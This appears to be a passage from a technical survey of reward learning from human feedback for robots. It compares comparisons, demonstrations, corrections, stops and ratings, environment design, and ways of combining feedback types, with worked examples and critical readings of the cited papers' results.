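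The method also depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, as Skalse and colleagues point out. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who pay more attention to some pairs than to others, so β varies from question to question. In that case, a 73 percent preference for one option could reflect a small difference in reward the user studied closely or a large one they barely looked at, and a bigger dataset wouldn't show which.

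Error-free answers can reveal more than order if the robot varies the options. A user who never makes mistakes accepts one extra unit of clearance for 2.9 extra units of time but refuses it for 3.1. The robot can search for the point where the answer changes to find the ratio between the two weights, although not their overall scale. Whether this works depends on the trade-offs the environment offers. Skalse and colleagues show that in some environments error-free comparisons of clips leave only the scale undetermined, while in others the comparisons are unaffected by any change to the rewards that preserves their order and keeps zero at zero.

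Risky choices are another way to measure how strong a preference is. Everyone prefers a dry laptop to a wet one, so a choice between the two doesn't show how bad a wet one is. But if a user accepts a 2 percent risk of a spill to save a minute and refuses a 5 percent risk, a spill must be between 20 and 50 times as bad as losing a minute. Error-free comparisons of outcomes that are certain may therefore not be enough for planning. A robot that has learned only to rank a quick delivery above a slow one, and a slow one above a spill, can't determine whether a risky shortcut is worth taking.

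Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, studied what an observer can learn about someone's preferences by watching their decisions without asking questions. One example is whether to quarantine a traveller who may have a dangerous disease. If a perfect test has come back negative, nobody would quarantine the traveller, so the decision shows nothing about how the decision-maker weighs freedom against public health. If the traveller has symptoms but hasn't been tested, the decision does give evidence of that trade-off. They prove that without uncertainty the observer can't learn the trade-off at all, even from someone who decides perfectly. With uncertainty, the number of decisions needed to learn it to precision ε is roughly proportional to 1/ε, provided enough of them are close calls. They extend the result to some people who decide imperfectly,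 for example because they ignore part of the information.

### Is one kind of feedback enough?

The argument that an agent needs several kinds of feedback has four steps:

1. An answer constrains the reward only along the difference in features between the options.
2. Each kind of feedback can compare only certain pairs of options.
3. Some differences between possible users therefore never show up in that kind of feedback, however much of it the agent gets.
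4. Those differences affect what the agent should do.

Larian and colleagues provide the most direct test. They assume linear rewards, for which step 1 is correct, and users who never make mistakes.

Step 2 holds for three of their four feedback types. A demonstration compares the best trajectory with others from the same starting point, and a correction compares two trajectories that also share a starting point. A stop compares halting with carrying on, so it constrains only the features along the trajectory the robot was following. If the robot takes the close route and the user stops it, the agent learns nothing about a person sitting at the far end of the desk, because neither the halted trajectory nor the planned one goes near that person.

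However, a comparison can pair any two trajectories. Larian and colleagues prove that, within one environment, unlimited comparisons rule out every reward that unlimited demonstrations, corrections or stops would. Adding any of these to unlimited comparisons would therefore rule out no more rewards, so step 3 fails.

The ranking is different when the number of queries is small, as it is in practice. Larian and colleagues measured how much of the space of possible weights remained feasible in one small grid with two features. Demonstrations left the least at every number of queries from 1 to 20, and comparisons came close only at about 15. With five queries, comparisons were second, followed by corrections and then stops. One demonstration yields many constraints because it compares the user's action in each state with all the alternatives, whereas one comparison yields a single constraint.

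These results may overstate the value of demonstrations, because Larian and colleagues counted a demonstration as one query even though it may take a user much longer than a click. They also picked the queries at random. With two weights, a well-chosen comparison can cut the feasible region in half, so five of them could reduce it to 1/32 of its size if the environment has suitable pairs of trajectories.

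The claim that comparisons are strictly better than the other types is weaker than it sounds. The proofs show that comparisons are at least as good. To get "strictly better", Larian and colleagues assume that some comparison contains information that the other type can't provide, and their appendix lists when this would be so. (The printed definitions for corrections and stops also include changes that the user would never make. The proofs work only if we leave those out.)

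The assumption holds for corrections only if trajectories have at least two starting points. Suppose every trajectory starts in the same place, as when the robot always picks up the cup from the same spot. A user who can change the robot's route into any other route can then express every comparison as a correction, so corrections and comparisons are equally informative. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a similar limit in reward models for language, where two items' scores are comparable only if the training comparisons connect them.

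Comparisons are at least as good as stops only if the agent can include halted trajectories in them. If it shows only complete deliveries, every option ends with the coffee in the user's hand, so the user's choices don't reveal how much they want the coffee. Pressing the stop button does give some evidence of this, because the user gives up the delivery to prevent something worse.

Step 4 is doubtful as well. Suppose the user has shown the robot the best route from every starting point. These demonstrations may not show which of two bad routes is worse, but that doesn't matter because the robot will take neither. The robot also can't choose where it starts, so it doesn't need to compare trips from different places. A smaller feasible set therefore doesn't improve its behaviour here, and the main limit is usually the number of questions rather than the number of feedback types. This changes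 when the robot moves to a new environment.

### When the environment hides a preference

Two users might both give clearance a weight of 3, while one gives time a weight of −1 and the other −10. In a kitchen where every possible trajectory takes equally long, including one that the user halts, their answers to any query have the same probabilities, whether the robot asks for comparisons, demonstrations, corrections or stops. But at the desk, the wide route is worth 2 to the first user and −7 to the second.

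Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose trajectories in a second environment can differ in their features in a direction that trajectories in the first cannot. Then some reward fits all possible feedback from the first environment but contradicts feedback from the second. They construct this reward by adding to the true weights a change in a direction that the first environment never tests. In the kitchen, that direction is the weight on time. The change affects no kitchen answer, but once it is large enough (more than 2 units in the cup example), it reverses the preference at the desk.

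An agent may not detect this problem. Suppose a robot in the kitchen keeps asking questions until none of them is informative. It would eventually stop asking, but its belief about the weight on time would still be as broad as at the start, unless its prior links that weight to the weight on clearance.

Lazzati and Metelli measure how much such ambiguity matters for a particular task, and call this measure the uninformativeness of the feedback. For planning, it is the worst-case regret that remains under the minimax-regret rule. Suppose the robot has learned in the kitchen that clearance has a weight of 3, and assumes that the weight on time is between −10 and 0. The uninformativeness is zero for another delivery in the kitchen, because the route with more clearance is always best. At the desk, the policy with the smallest worst-case regret takes the wide route 30 percent of the time, and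 its average loss could still be as high as 2.1 units. According to Lazzati and Metelli, most reward-learning methods instead pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and treat it as the true one.

Larian and colleagues also drew the feasible regions for 200 random layouts of a six-square grid. Some layouts restricted the weights to a narrow range, while others left a wide one. But they calculated these regions from demonstrations alone, so the drawings don't show how often a layout would prevent every kind of feedback from revealing a preference.

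### Learning in several environments

Amin and Singh call ambiguity "experimental" if observing the agent in other environments could remove it. In one of their mazes, an agent always walks to square x. It might care only about x, or it might also like square y, which lies on the way. Moving the walls so that y is no longer on the way shows which is true, and placing x eleven steps away and y four steps away shows how much the agent likes x compared with y.

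If the observer can design environments without any restrictions, Amin and Singh need surprisingly few of them:

1. Pair up the states and let the person choose between the two in each pair. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. Find the worst state in the same way.
2. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble on the best and worst states. Adjust the odds until the person is almost indifferent.

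The second step uses the standard gamble again, built into an environment and run for all states at once. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 100 states and a precision of one part in a thousand, about two dozen would be enough. This assumes that the person acts perfectly and that the observer sees what they would do in every state. Amin and Singh also tried to recover the rewards in a ten-by-ten maze from a single environment. The highest reward was 10, and their best attempt was still off by more than 5 on at least one square.

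Real observers have to choose from the environments they can build. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the one in which the agent would do worst with its current belief:

max_T min_π E[ V*(T, R) − V(π, T, R) ]

Here T is an environment, π is a policy, V* is the best achievable total reward, and the average runs over the posterior. With "careful" and "fast" equally likely, the robot expects to lose nothing in the kitchen, because both users prefer more clearance there. At the desk it expects to lose 0.5 units even with its better choice, so it asks for a demonstration there. If this expected loss falls to zero in every available environment, planning with the average reward is optimal in all of them.

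In a maze with three goals, the demonstrator always walked to the nearest one, so repeated demonstrations in one maze revealed only that goal. Two demonstrations in each of three mazes chosen by the formula revealed all three goals and the lava. Three random mazes didn't reveal all the goals, and some random mazes were impossible to solve.

For larger problems, Kleine Buening and colleagues replaced the posterior with a set of single reward estimates. They gave each method 50 demonstrations and tested the learned reward in ten new environments. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

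| Task | One environment | Several, picked at random | Several, picked by the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 52 | 53 | 71 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 34 | 56 | 52 |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 16 | 40 | 35 |
| Swimmer (swimming robot) | 44 | 53 | 69 |

Using several environments helped on every task, though only barely in the maze when the environments were chosen at random. The evidence for choosing them carefully is weaker. Careful choice scored higher than random choice in the maze and on Swimmer, but both gains are less than twice their standard errors, and random choice scored slightly higher on the other two tasks. Learning a reward wasn't always the best approach, since a program that copied the expert's actions scored 130 on Swimmer.

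An agent that asks for comparisons can show the user pictures of imaginary environments, so it doesn't need to build them. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) does this for delivery robots. Its method, CRED, draws several sets of weights from the posterior, computes the best route for each, and finds the pair of routes with the highest information gain. It repeats this on different imaginary maps and asks the user to compare the most informative pair it finds.

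Tung and colleagues tested CRED with ten simulated users on maps with different kinds of terrain. On new maps, its routes fell 0.7 percent short of the best possible reward, compared with 4.4 percent for the best competing method. Each half of the method did worse alone. The shortfall was 4.5 percent when comparing routes for different weights on a fixed map, and 4.8 percent when using imaginary maps with a simpler way of generating routes. CRED also did better in a second test on street maps, but there the competing method fell only 0.3 percent short. It is still unknown whether real people judge an imaginary street as they would a real one.

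Larian and colleagues' algorithm, HSCOT, chooses both environments and feedback queries. It lists all the constraints that any answer in any training environment could provide. It repeatedly adds the environment that contributes the most new constraints, then picks queries in the same way. They tested it on two sets of 50 grid environments, keeping 10 of each set for the final test. In the first set, HSCOT reached zero regret in the unseen environments with each of the four feedback types alone, while the same number of randomly chosen queries left substantial regret. In the second, where the agent had to avoid lava, HSCOT's regret was close to zero.

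Stops remained the weakest type of feedback. In the lava environments, they required an average of 12 training environments, while demonstrations required 5.5. Larian and colleagues' maps of individual environments show an average regret of 0.188 for stops and zero for the other three types. With random queries, though, stops did better than comparisons in the lava environments, because users pressed the button just before the robot entered the lava, while the two trajectories in most random pairs touched the same amount of lava.

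HSCOT is a best case because it uses the true reward to pick the most instructive examples, as a teacher would. An agent still learning the reward has to choose its environments using only its current belief, as Kleine Buening and colleagues' method does.

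## Combining several kinds of feedback

People who work with a robot rarely stick to one kind of feedback. They might compare two routes in the morning, rate a delivery at lunch and grab the robot's arm in the afternoon. Bayes' rule can use all of it at once:

p(R | D) ∝ p(R) × p(D₁ | R) × p(D₂ | R) × …

Each numbered D is all the feedback of one kind, and its probability comes from the response model for that kind. The product of these probabilities is the joint likelihood. The formula holds if the different kinds of feedback are independent once we know what the user wants.

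Suppose the user picks the wide route in a comparison and later rates a wide delivery "good". A careful user is 3.28 times as likely as a fast one to pick the wide route. With the cutpoints used earlier (−0.5 and 1.5), a careful user is also 8.2 times as likely to give the "good" rating. Together the two answers are 26.9 times as likely from a careful user, so the belief that the user is careful rises from 50 to 96.4 percent.

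Researchers also combine feedback by learning separately from each kind and averaging the results, or by training one model on a sum of losses, with a weight for each kind that they choose by hand. Giving one kind a weight of 2 has the same effect as squaring its likelihood.

| Method | Belief in "careful" |
|---|---|
| Multiply the likelihoods | 96.4% |
| Average the two separate beliefs | 82.9% |
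| Multiply, with weight ½ on the rating | 90.4% |
| Multiply, with weight 2 on the rating | 99.5% |

The average is lower than the 89.1 percent that the rating alone would justify, even though both answers support the same conclusion. An average always lies between its inputs, so averaging can't make two pieces of evidence reinforce each other. The hand-set weights do allow this, but the result then depends on a number that contains no information about the user.

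Multiplying can also give the wrong result. If the user misjudged the distance to the laptop, that mistake may have influenced both answers, in which case 96.4 percent is too high.

### Averaging six reward models

Metz and colleagues tested averaging on six kinds of simulated feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions. Each description gave the average reward for a cluster of similar states and actions. They trained a separate reward network on 10,000 pieces of each kind of feedback, then used the networks to train agents on ten tasks, including robot walking and highway driving.

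Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions generally worked best, but demonstrations worked best for the swimming robot. The success of descriptions isn't very surprising, because the program generated them by averaging the true reward over a small region. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that real descriptions would be hard to collect.

Averaging the outputs of all six networks worked as well as the best single kind of feedback for HalfCheetah, a running robot. For Walker2d, a walking robot, the average did no better than a typical single kind, and sometimes worse. In preliminary tests, combining a selection of the kinds did better than combining all six.

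A second version gave more weight to networks that were more certain, which is closer to Bayes' rule. If two beliefs are bell curves, multiplying them gives a curve whose mean is a weighted average of their means, with more weight on the narrower one. But this only works if both networks measure reward in the same unit and their uncertainty is well calibrated. Baur and colleagues object that researchers have to reconcile the different scales of separately trained networks, and Metz and colleagues name poor calibration as a possible limitation.

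### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

Most research on mixed feedback has combined demonstrations with comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues designed a method for this in 2020, called DemPref. A demonstration gives the agent a rough idea of everything the user wants, and the comparisons then settle the details. After the demonstrations, the agent's belief is

p₀(w) ∝ p(w) × exp(β_D w · Σ Φ(ξ_D))

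where the sum runs over the demonstrations and β_D is the demonstrator's rationality coefficient. This belief serves as the prior for the comparisons. In most experiments they set β_D to 0.02, compared with 1 for comparisons.

The formula omits the denominator in the Boltzmann probability of a demonstration, which sums over everything the user could have shown. That sum depends on the weights, so it doesn't cancel. Suppose β_D is 1, the user demonstrates the wide route, and the robot measures features relative to the close route. The formula then gives odds of exp(2 + 1), about 20 to 1, or a belief in "careful" of 95.3 percent. The full model gives 76.6 percent. If both routes took five more units of time, the formula would give 99.97 percent, although the user's choice would be the same. With a β_D as low as 0.02, the omission does little harm as long as the agent measures features relative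 to an average trajectory.

In the first simulations, a program that optimised the true reward supplied the demonstrations. With one demonstration and 10 comparisons, the agent estimated the weights about as accurately as it did with no demonstration and 30 comparisons in a driving task, 35 in a moon-landing task and 20 in a robot-arm task. Using three demonstrations instead of one slowed learning in the robot-arm task. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to poor demonstrations that concentrated the belief around the wrong weights.

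Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block and staying low. They steered it with a keyboard, which many found difficult. Each person used one system that learned from five demonstrations and another that learned from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Participants judged that the robot did the task better with the second system, and they preferred that system for future use, though they didn't rate it as significantly easier.

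The robots that learned only from demonstrations often gave too much weight to avoiding the block. In a test scene where the block stood closer, some didn't reach for the goal. So adding comparisons clearly helped, but it's less clear whether the demonstrations did, because nobody trained a robot with comparisons alone.

### Does the order matter?

Bıyık and colleagues also argue that demonstrations should come before comparisons. They prove that an agent that chooses comparisons by information gain learns at least as much in this order as in the reverse.

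The proof splits the total information into what the demonstrations provide and what the comparisons add. The first part is the same in both orders. The proof then relies on the claim that the comparisons the agent picks after seeing the demonstrations add at least as much as those it would have picked without them.

This is true by definition for a single comparison, since the agent picks the most informative one given what it has seen. It isn't guaranteed for several comparisons, because the agent picks each one greedily, and a series chosen that way can be worse than some other series.

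A small counterexample, which isn't in the paper, shows how this can happen. The user has a favourite spot for the cup on one of two desks. Each desk has nine spots, in three rows and three columns, and all 18 are equally likely. A demonstration would reveal the desk but nothing else. The robot can ask two of these questions:

- Row: which row is it in?
- Column: which column is it in?
- Region: on the left desk, is it among the four spots where the first two rows meet the first two columns, the two others in those rows, the two others in those columns, or the last corner?

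The user always answers correctly, except that someone whose spot is on the right desk answers the region question at random.

Suppose the demonstration comes first and shows the left desk. The region question would then provide 1.84 bits, and the row and column questions would provide 1.58 each, so the robot asks about the region. After that, asking for the row or the column adds only 0.67 bits, for a total of 2.50. Asking for both the row and the column would have provided 3.17.

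A robot that hasn't seen the demonstration doesn't make this mistake. It doesn't know which desk the user means, so the region question would give it only 0.96 bits, and it asks for the row and the column instead. Including the 1 bit from the demonstration, it learns 4.17 bits in total, compared with an average of 3.84 for the robot that started with the demonstration.

The advice may still be good in practice. Bıyık and colleagues compared the two orders on four simulated tasks, with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Starting with the demonstration was consistently better, but only slightly. Leaving it out made a much bigger difference, especially in the first few questions. However, the demonstration was the best trajectory available for the simulated user, so it couldn't mislead the agent. When people demonstrate badly or overlook a feature, the agent may need its first comparisons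 to correct the prior, as in the work by Merker and colleagues.

### Four kinds in one model

Baur and colleagues' system, MAVRL, learns from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops together. It keeps AVRIL's two networks and training objective, except that it replaces the term for demonstrations with a sum of the log-probabilities of all four kinds of feedback.

On small grid maps, each kind of feedback left a recognisable pattern in the inferred reward:

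- Demonstrations gave confident estimates along the demonstrated path and left much of the map uncertain.
- Comparisons covered more of the map, but could give a high reward to squares that trajectories merely passed through often.
- Ratings located the goal but revealed little about the area around it.
- Stops marked the bad areas and gave little guidance about where to go instead.

The response models help explain these patterns. For example, a comparison applies to a whole trajectory, so a square that appears in many of the preferred trajectories gets some of the credit. When Baur and colleagues combined the kinds of feedback, the inferred map looked much more like the true one.

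The paper tests the resulting behaviour on three grid maps and three standard control problems. A score of 0 matches random behaviour, and 100 matches an agent trained on the true reward. In the conference version, combining all four kinds of feedback gives scores between 93.5 and 100 on every task.

Combining kinds of feedback didn't reliably beat using a single kind on LunarLander, a task in which the agent lands a spacecraft. Demonstrations alone scored 115.7 there, better than training on the true reward. In a plain-language summary, Baur and colleagues nonetheless write that combining kinds "reliably beat using any single type alone".

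The experiment also favours the model that combines all four kinds of feedback, because the amount of each kind was fixed and this model received all of it. In an earlier version of the paper, the grid tasks used 64 comparisons, one demonstration, 64 ratings and 256 stops, so the combined model had 385 pieces of feedback, while the model with only comparisons had 64.

Even with this advantage, extra feedback sometimes made the agent perform worse. In the earlier version, an agent trained on 32 demonstrations scored 115.6 on LunarLander, but adding 1,024 comparisons lowered the score to 30.0. With an exact posterior, a suitable prior and correct response models, more feedback shouldn't make an agent's decisions worse on average. A drop this large therefore suggests a problem with the approximation, the prior or the training.

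In the earlier version, Baur and colleagues also tested the learned rewards in changed environments. They made actions less reliable on a grid map, altered the proportions of a double pendulum, and gave LunarLander stronger gravity and wind. They kept each learned reward and trained a new policy on it. Policies based on all four kinds of feedback lost less performance than those based on one kind, and less than a program that simply copied the demonstrator.

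### The same amount of feedback

The conference version adds a fairer test, in which every combination gets the same total: 256 pieces of feedback on LunarLander and 64 on the other tasks. On two control problems, Acrobot and CartPole, nearly everything scored above 97. The rest are more interesting:

| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | Best pair | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
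| Cliff map | 59.0 | 45.4 | 61.6 | 16.9 | 99.1 (demonstrations, ratings) | 61.9 |
| Sparse map | 70.0 | 60.7 | 64.7 | 15.0 | 88.2 (demonstrations, ratings) | 52.9 |
| Trap map | 74.5 | 45.0 | 59.2 | 41.7 | 75.5 (comparisons, ratings) | 46.3 |
| LunarLander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 101.4 (demonstrations, ratings) | 112.4 |

With equal amounts of feedback, the advantage of using all four kinds disappears. Comparisons alone did better than all four combined on the sparse and trap maps, ratings alone did about as well on the cliff map, and demonstrations alone did slightly better on LunarLander.

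Some pairs of feedback types did very well. On the cliff map, demonstrations and ratings together scored 99.1, far above either alone. They plausibly complement each other, since demonstrations show a safe path and ratings identify the goal. The other wins are less certain, because most scores on the cliff and sparse maps have standard errors of about 10 points, and the best of six pairs will look good partly by luck.

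The table may slightly understate how well the full combination can do. For each task and combination, a search program tried between 125 and 200 settings, including how to divide the feedback among the kinds. With all four kinds, it could have assigned nearly all the feedback to comparisons and come close to the score for comparisons alone. The full combination didn't come close to that score on the trap map, which suggests that the search didn't find the best division. The search also judged each setting by how well the agent did on the true reward, which would be impossible with a real user.

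The trap map also shows that a more accurate reward doesn't always produce better behaviour. Baur and colleagues measured the distance between the learned and true rewards, ignoring differences that never affect the best policy. Combining all four kinds of feedback gave the smallest distance, 0.478, compared with 0.633 for comparisons alone, but comparisons alone produced much better behaviour. Similarly, Metz and colleagues found that their learned rewards for Ant, a four-legged robot, followed the true reward closely but produced poor walking, while less accurate rewards for a humanoid robot worked well.

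### When one kind of feedback is wrong

If several kinds of feedback describe the same reward, the good ones might make up for a bad one. Baur and colleagues tested this on the grid maps by changing how the simulated user gave feedback without updating the model to match. They lowered the user's β to 0.01 for comparisons, where the model assumed 5, and to 0.1 for demonstrations, where it assumed 10. They also added noise to the ratings and made the user much slower to press the stop button than the model assumed.

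The table shows how much of its original score the four-kind model kept.

| What they corrupted | Cliff map | Sparse map | Trap map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 90% | 90% | 96% |
| Demonstrations | 38% | 50% | 77% |
| Ratings | 100% | 100% | 105% |
| Stops | 100% | 90% | 105% |
| All four | 43% | 50% | 56% |

The model was robust to corrupted comparisons, ratings or stops. On the cliff and sparse maps, corrupting the demonstrations did about as much damage as corrupting all the feedback at once.

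One likely reason is that random comparisons contradict one another, so their effects partly cancel. The model treats a random walk across the map as a long series of nearly perfect decisions, and there may be few other demonstrations to contradict it. Ghosal and colleagues showed that overestimating β is more dangerous than underestimating it, and here the model's β was a hundred times too high.

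The other kinds of feedback did limit the damage. With corrupted demonstrations, the four-kind model scored 38, 50 and 73 on the three maps, while a model trained only on such demonstrations scored 15, 10 and 43. Baur and colleagues don't report results for comparisons, ratings and stops without demonstrations, so it's hard to tell whether the agent would have done better by ignoring the corrupted ones. The four-kind model also started from scores of 95 to 100, far above its scores in the equal-budget test.

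### Where the weights went

Baur and colleagues present MAVRL as a way to avoid balancing different kinds of feedback by hand. They contrast it with earlier robotics work by Mehta and Losey, in which design choices, such as how often to sample each kind of feedback, determined how much it counted. In MAVRL, the noise assumed in each kind's response model determines how much that kind counts.

But someone still has to choose how much noise to assume. If the robot assumes β = 2 instead of 1 for a comparison, the answer "wide" becomes 8.2 times as likely from a careful user as from a fast one, up from 3.28 times. Giving the comparison a weight of 2 would raise the ratio to 10.7. The two changes have similar effects, so a researcher who guesses β is still setting weights by guesswork.

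One advantage of noise parameters over weights is that researchers can check them, because they describe the user. They can give the user a known goal, count the user's mistakes and estimate β, as Ghosal and colleagues did. No experiment on the user can show that 0.5 is the right weight for ratings. MAVRL can also learn the cutpoints for ratings from the data. In the main tests, though, the simulated users and the response models had matching values of β, which wouldn't happen with a real user.

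The training objective still has one weight for the prior and another for the consistency between the two networks, and the search program tuned both. The printed formula also averages the log-probabilities of the answers of each kind instead of adding them up, which weights the kinds in a way that doesn't come from Bayes' rule. Under Bayes' rule, three "wide" answers in a row raise the belief in "careful" to 97.2 percent. With averaging, the three answers count as one, as would sixty-four comparisons, and the belief stops at 76.6 percent.

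### Choosing which kind to ask for

DemPref fixes the order of the feedback types in advance, and MAVRL uses whatever feedback it gets. An agent could also choose whether to request a comparison, a demonstration or something else next.

Callaghan (2023), in *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, describes a system, INQUIRE, that does this with four kinds of feedback. For each one, Callaghan defines what the robot can show and how the person can respond:

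| Kind | What the robot shows | What the person can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Nothing but the starting point | Any trajectory from there |
| Comparison | Two trajectories | One of the two |
| Correction | One trajectory | Any better trajectory |
| Yes or no | One trajectory | Good or bad |

Every possible answer divides trajectories into those the person accepts and those they reject. This makes the four kinds of feedback comparable, so the robot can calculate the expected information gain of its best question of each kind and ask the one with the highest gain.

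A comparison can be more informative than a demonstration. In the cup example, suppose the user can demonstrate the close, middle or wide route, with β = 1 and both kinds of user equally likely at the start. A demonstration provides 0.18 bits on average, while a comparison between the wide and close routes provides 0.30, because both kinds of user often demonstrate the uninformative middle route.

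In four simulated tasks, INQUIRE learned more accurate rewards and performed better than two existing methods, which used either a single kind of feedback or a fixed pattern. It did particularly well when the robot had to ask from a starting point where it had already received feedback. Another request of the same kind may add little there, but INQUIRE can switch to a different kind.

INQUIRE estimates information gain using a sample of random trajectories instead of all possible ones. In a difficult task, random trajectories may rarely include anything a person would demonstrate, which could make the estimates for demonstrations and corrections unreliable.

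INQUIRE can also take the person's effort into account, though a researcher has to choose the values that represent it. Bıyık and colleagues similarly expect that when an agent can request several kinds of feedback, the best order will depend on how informative each kind is and how much effort it takes.

An agent can also choose questions based on what the answers would reveal about the best policy, rather than about the reward. IDRL, a method by Lindner and colleagues, does this and accommodates different kinds of questions.

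The best kind of feedback to ask for also depends on how the agent represents the reward. In a second set of simulations, Callaghan compared three representations: ordinary feature weights, a version that also learns a preferred value for each feature, such as a particular distance from the laptop, and a simpler version that chooses among preset values. The representation affected how often the agent asked for each kind of feedback, and the agent usually learned best when its representation matched the teacher's.

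### Mixed feedback from people

Nearly all of these results come from simulated users, whose feedback follows a known formula and isn't affected by switching from one kind to another. Baur et al. and Metz et al. both name real human feedback as a next step.

In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2020), Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues collected two kinds of feedback from people trying different gaits in an exoskeleton. The wearers compared each trial with another and could also suggest an improvement, such as a longer step. The algorithm, CoSpar, treats a suggestion as another comparison, in which the wearer prefers the suggested gait to the one they just tried.

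Comparisons suit this task well because few people could demonstrate a good gait for a leg exoskeleton or rate its comfort numerically, but they can tell which of two gaits feels better. In these trials, CoSpar consistently found settings that the wearers preferred. Because the prototype is small, it shows that people can give both comparisons and suggestions in one session, but not how much the suggestions add.
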